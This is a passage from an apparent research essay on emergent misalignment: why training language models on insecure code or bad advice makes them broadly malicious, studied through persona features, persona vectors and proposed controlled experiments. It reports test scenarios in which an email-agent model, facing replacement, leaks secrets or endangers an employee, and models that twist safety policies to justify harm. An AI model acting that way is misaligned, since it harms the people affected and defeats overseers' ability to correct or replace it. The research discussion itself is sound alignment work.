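A control shows that the insecure code alone did not cause the change. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, training on the same replies did not make the model broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the replies matters. This fits Marks and colleagues' explanation in terms of character, since a programmer who writes flawed code on request is just following instructions.

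A defender of the network account could say that the model learned one general aim, harming people, and treats insecure code and bad advice as instances of it. That would be a case of Ngo's value systematization. But Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which fits a malicious way of behaving better than a plan to cause harm.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that an adopted character carries the change. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. They then steered the model with the 1,000 most promising features. The feature with the strongest effect responded most, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally questionable characters.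 Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice also mentioned playing a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

Many of the other influential features involved sarcasm and satire. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction. Absurd answers suit a sarcastic character but do little to advance a harmful aim.

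The training also weakened the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a feature that is most active where the assistant's reply begins. This feature lost more activity than any other when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But removing such helpful features from the original model often did little to make it malicious. So losing the assistant's character and gaining a malicious one seem to be partly separate changes.

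### How much one direction explains

Researchers can also make a steering vector for a character trait, called a *persona vector*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of the trait, and that measuring the model's activity along the vector shows whether training has changed the trait. Researchers have combined vectors for the five standard dimensions of human personality, which suggests that describing a full character takes several directions.

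In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a single persona direction from a misaligned version of Qwen2.5 32B and added it to a model that shared only its pretraining. That model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. Removing another model's own persona direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

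The direction therefore affects many kinds of answer at once, as the common-cause account predicts. But the transplant had a small effect, and removing the direction left about half of the misalignment in place. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the model on bad medical advice by changing all its weights, steering it away from the direction during training raised misalignment instead of reducing it, from about 19% to 28%, and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller model.

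*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than turning the assistant into a villain. It proposes a test in which researchers would train a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep giving its original questionnaire answers when it plays various other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, the damage could not be the whole explanation.

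These findings show that values can move together, strongly and in a consistent direction, without one being a reason for another. They don't show that ordinary values, such as an assistant's liking for knowledge, depend on character as much as malice does, since malice is an extreme trait that is vividly portrayed in fiction.

### Cream cheese and its reasons

Li and colleagues gave two copies of a model different explanations for the same cheese preferences, then trained both copies on those preferences. The training strengthened thrift in one copy and pro-American views in the other. This initially looks like good evidence that the change depends on the reasons behind the preferences.

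But the documents described the model's own intended values, so they also described a character, and a model can evidently act out a character it has only read about. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model read many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

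The cheese training could then have worked as evidence about which character the model was. Suppose that, after reading the documents, the model gave a probability of 0.5 to being the thrifty assistant they described, and 0.5 to being an assistant with no view on prices. Suppose also that the thrifty assistant picks cream cheese over Brie 90% of the time and the other assistant picks it 50% of the time. After *n* examples of picking cream cheese, the probability of being the thrifty one is

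$$P(\text{thrifty}|n) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^n}{0.5 \times 0.9^n + 0.5 \times 0.5^n}$$

The model's confidence that it is thrifty rises to 0.64 after one example and 0.95 after five, so it comes to prefer cheaper clothes and paintings as well. For this to happen, the thrifty assistant only has to like both cream cheese and cheap things, and doesn't have to like cream cheese *because* it is cheap.

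The result therefore doesn't show whether reasons or character caused the change. A further experiment could test this by comparing two sets of documents. One set would say that the assistant likes cream cheese because it is affordable. The other would say that the assistant likes cream cheese for its texture and, separately, likes affordable things. Both describe an assistant with the same two preferences. If the cheese training strengthened the preference for affordable things equally after either set, the character would explain the result. A much larger increase after the first set would mean that the stated reason had made a difference.

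### Rules with and without explanations

Li and colleagues also used scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The model had read documents explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why it should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. Some of the documents drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The model had then been trained on simple conversations that showed the intended behaviour.

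With both training stages, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, Qwen3's rate came close to zero with or without the documents.

If a model resists replacement because it believes its survival serves some good end, an argument against that belief should weaken the resistance. The documents may have worked this way. They may also have worked by describing an assistant that faces its own end calmly, a character trait that a model could adopt without an argument.

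The researchers compared bare rules, subrules and explanations using the same scenarios, with the same amount of training for each document. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of explanations. Qwen3 32B twisted a safety policy to justify a harmful act 6% of the time with bare rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations. The order was the same for Qwen2.5 32B.

Because the two longer documents were equally long, the extra text alone can't explain the difference between their results. But explanations also reveal more about a character than subrules do. Someone who cares about a rule's purpose is less likely to look for loopholes than someone who merely obeys it. A useful control would describe an assistant that cares just as sincerely about its rules, but for reasons that don't support them. If it twisted its policies as rarely as the assistant with good reasons, sincerity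 would explain the difference.

### Holding the character fixed

To isolate a belief's effect, researchers would need to change the belief without changing the character. They could give two copies of one model the same description of their character, then run the experiment with the invented training course, teaching only one copy that the course leads to success. The documents about the course should never mention AI systems. If the network account is right, the copy that learned this should value the course more than the other copy does, and both should value success equally.

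The documents might still shift the character a little, so the researchers should measure it before and after with persona vectors and questionnaires. They could also borrow the method from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* and train each copy to keep its earlier questionnaire answers while it learns about the course. Any remaining shift could then be subtracted. If *Δp* is the difference between the copies along a persona vector, and *λ* is how much one unit of that vector changes the value of an outcome *i*, then

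$$\Delta V_i = \lambda_i\,\Delta p + B_i$$

where *B* is the part that depends on the belief. Suppose the copies' ratings of the course differ by 5 points, the copies are 0.5 units apart along the vector, and steering by one unit raises the rating of the course by 2 points. The character then accounts for 1 point and the belief for 4. Success and friendship should have a *B* of zero. Drake and Eberstadt's results are a warning here, because the effect of a persona direction can vary with the method of training, so an estimate of *λ* from steering may be wrong.

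The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a character that doesn't care about success. The belief about the course should make almost no difference to this character, since it has no use for the course as a means to success. If the belief raised the rating of the course by 4 points for both characters, the documents probably just made the course sound appealing.

No published study has done all this. The closest is the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, who gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about graders. They varied only which authority wanted which behaviour, and also used models that cared about the grader to different degrees. They did not check whether the two copies still had the same character afterwards. Learning that a grader rewards broken promises could make a model see itself as the kind of assistant that breaks them, which could explain some of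 the gap between the copies.

The check would not be difficult. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned versions of GPT-4o from normal ones by measuring a feature's activity on a single prompt. One of the models in the grader experiment, gpt-oss-120b, has public weights, so outside researchers could retrain it on both sets of beliefs and compare the copies in the same way.
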